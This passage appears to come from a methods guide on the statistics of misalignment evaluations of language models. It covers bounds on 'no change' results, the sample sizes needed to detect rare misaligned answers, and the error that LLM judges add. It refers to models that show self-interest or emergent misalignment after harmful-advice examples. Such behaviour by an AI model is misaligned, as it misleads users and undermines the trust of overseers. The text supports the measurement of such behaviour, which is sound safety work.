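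A change to the prompt can also fail to have the intended effect. Kaplan placed 100 exchanges with harmful medical advice before each of his questions, written as if Qwen had given the advice. The self-interest score was only 0.9 points away from its value after 100 exchanges of correct advice. Qwen left 55 of 790 questions unanswered after the harmful advice and none after the correct advice. The small difference in score could mean that the examples didn't affect Qwen's self-interest, or that they did but reasoning, which was on, kept the effect out of its answers.

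### From "no change found" to a bound

The 11.3% increase for Claude after a meaningless prefix was not significant, but that doesn't show that such prefixes have no effect. To support a claim of no meaningful change, a researcher has to choose a limit, such as 5 points, and show that the data rule out larger changes. This takes two tests, one against a fall and one against a rise of 5 points or more, each at the 5% level. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5.

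None of the changes in self-interest below was significant, but Kaplan's bounds, each the end of the 90% interval farther from zero, differ widely.

| Comparison | Change, in points | 90% interval | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% harmful | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | 2.9 |
| The same, repeated training run | −2.3 | −4.3 to 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% harmful | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | 9.2 |
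| Llama, correct advice compared with no fine-tuning | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | 8.6 |

Of the four tests, only the two with reasoning on rule out a change of 5 points. With reasoning off, a harmful share of 25% may have lowered the score by 9 points or not at all. Kaplan says the change with reasoning off grows steadily from a 25% share, but the evidence is clear only from 50%.

These bounds are weaker than they look. Kaplan calculated them after the experiments and had not set the 5-point limit in advance as a formal test, though he had set a limit of 0.3 rating points in advance for his study of answer quality. The bounds for the reasoning-on tests also leave out differences between server instances. Adding 3 points for those would raise the bound of 2.9 to about 6.

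A researcher can plan a study to put a bound on a change in the same way as for a minimum detectable change. Each end of a 90% interval lies 1.64 standard errors from the measured difference. If nothing has changed, the measured difference has an 80% chance of falling within 1.28 standard errors of zero. To have an 80% chance of showing, in that case, that any change is smaller than 5 points, the study needs a standard error of 5/(1.64 + 1.28), or 1.7 points. Its minimum detectable change is then 4.8 points, so a study able to detect a 5-point change is also about the right size to rule one out.

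### Rare answers

Studies of misaligned models often report rates below 1%. To detect the rise from 0.4% to 0.9% in Kaplan's example, a researcher needs this many independent answers from each version:

$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.0129}{0.005^2} \approx 4{,}000$$

On average, 4,000 answers would include 16 misaligned ones before the change and 36 after it. With 400 answers, the averages would be 1.6 and 3.6, and the count before the change could easily be the higher one by chance.

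In Kaplan's data, however, answers to different wordings of a question were correlated, which multiplied the variance by up to three. That would raise the requirement to about 12,000 answers per version. A well-known test of emergent misalignment has only eight questions, so asking them thousands of times would give precise rates for those eight but little evidence about other questions.

Detecting a change takes far fewer answers on questions where the model is less certain. A rise from 0.4% to 0.9% multiplies the odds of a misaligned answer by 2.26. If an update multiplies the odds on other questions by the same factor, the number of answers needed falls steeply as the starting rate rises.

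| Misaligned before | Misaligned after | Independent answers needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.9% | 4,000 |
| 5% | 10.6% | 350 |
| 20% | 36.1% | 120 |

A researcher who cares about the rare answers themselves, such as instructions for a serious crime, still has to collect thousands of replies.

If a test finds no misaligned answers among *n* independent answers, the 95% upper limit for the true rate is about 3/*n*. With 100 harmful exchanges in the prompt, Qwen answered 194 medical questions and the judge found no harmful answers, so the limit is about 1.5%. But the judge recognized only 77% of answers known to be harmful, which raises the limit to about 2%.

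### Why Kaplan and Messing differ on judges

Kaplan found that the judge contributed 2% to 16% of the variability in his comparisons, and concluded that adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge. But in Messing's safety test, the choice of judge was the largest source of error, at 43.8% of the variance.

Kaplan's percentages describe how much one judge's inconsistency adds to a comparison between two versions of a model, while Messing's figure reflects differences in strictness between three judges. Kaplan's judge scored the same 600 replies twice and gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Repeat ratings by the same judge added almost nothing in Messing's test either.

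In the September study of answer quality, Kaplan had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the same answers twice and found that its random error had a standard deviation of 0.26 points on the seven-point scale. Averaging over 220 prompts reduces that error to less than 0.02 points. Claude Opus 5's ratings were on average 0.36 points lower than Sonnet's, and adding prompts doesn't shrink that gap. Replacing Sonnet with Opus between two waves would have produced a false change larger than 0.3 points, which Kaplan had chosen as the smallest difference worth detecting.

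Kaplan's conclusion therefore holds when one judge rates every version being compared, and Messing's holds when a score should not depend on the choice of judge. Even a single judge may favor the style of one version. A third judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated some of the September answers, and its average difference from Sonnet varied between versions of the model by up to 0.2 points in either direction. Some of that variation must be chance, since Gemini rated only about 28 answers per version. If any of it is real, the measured size of a change depends partly on which judge is used, even when the same judge rates every version.
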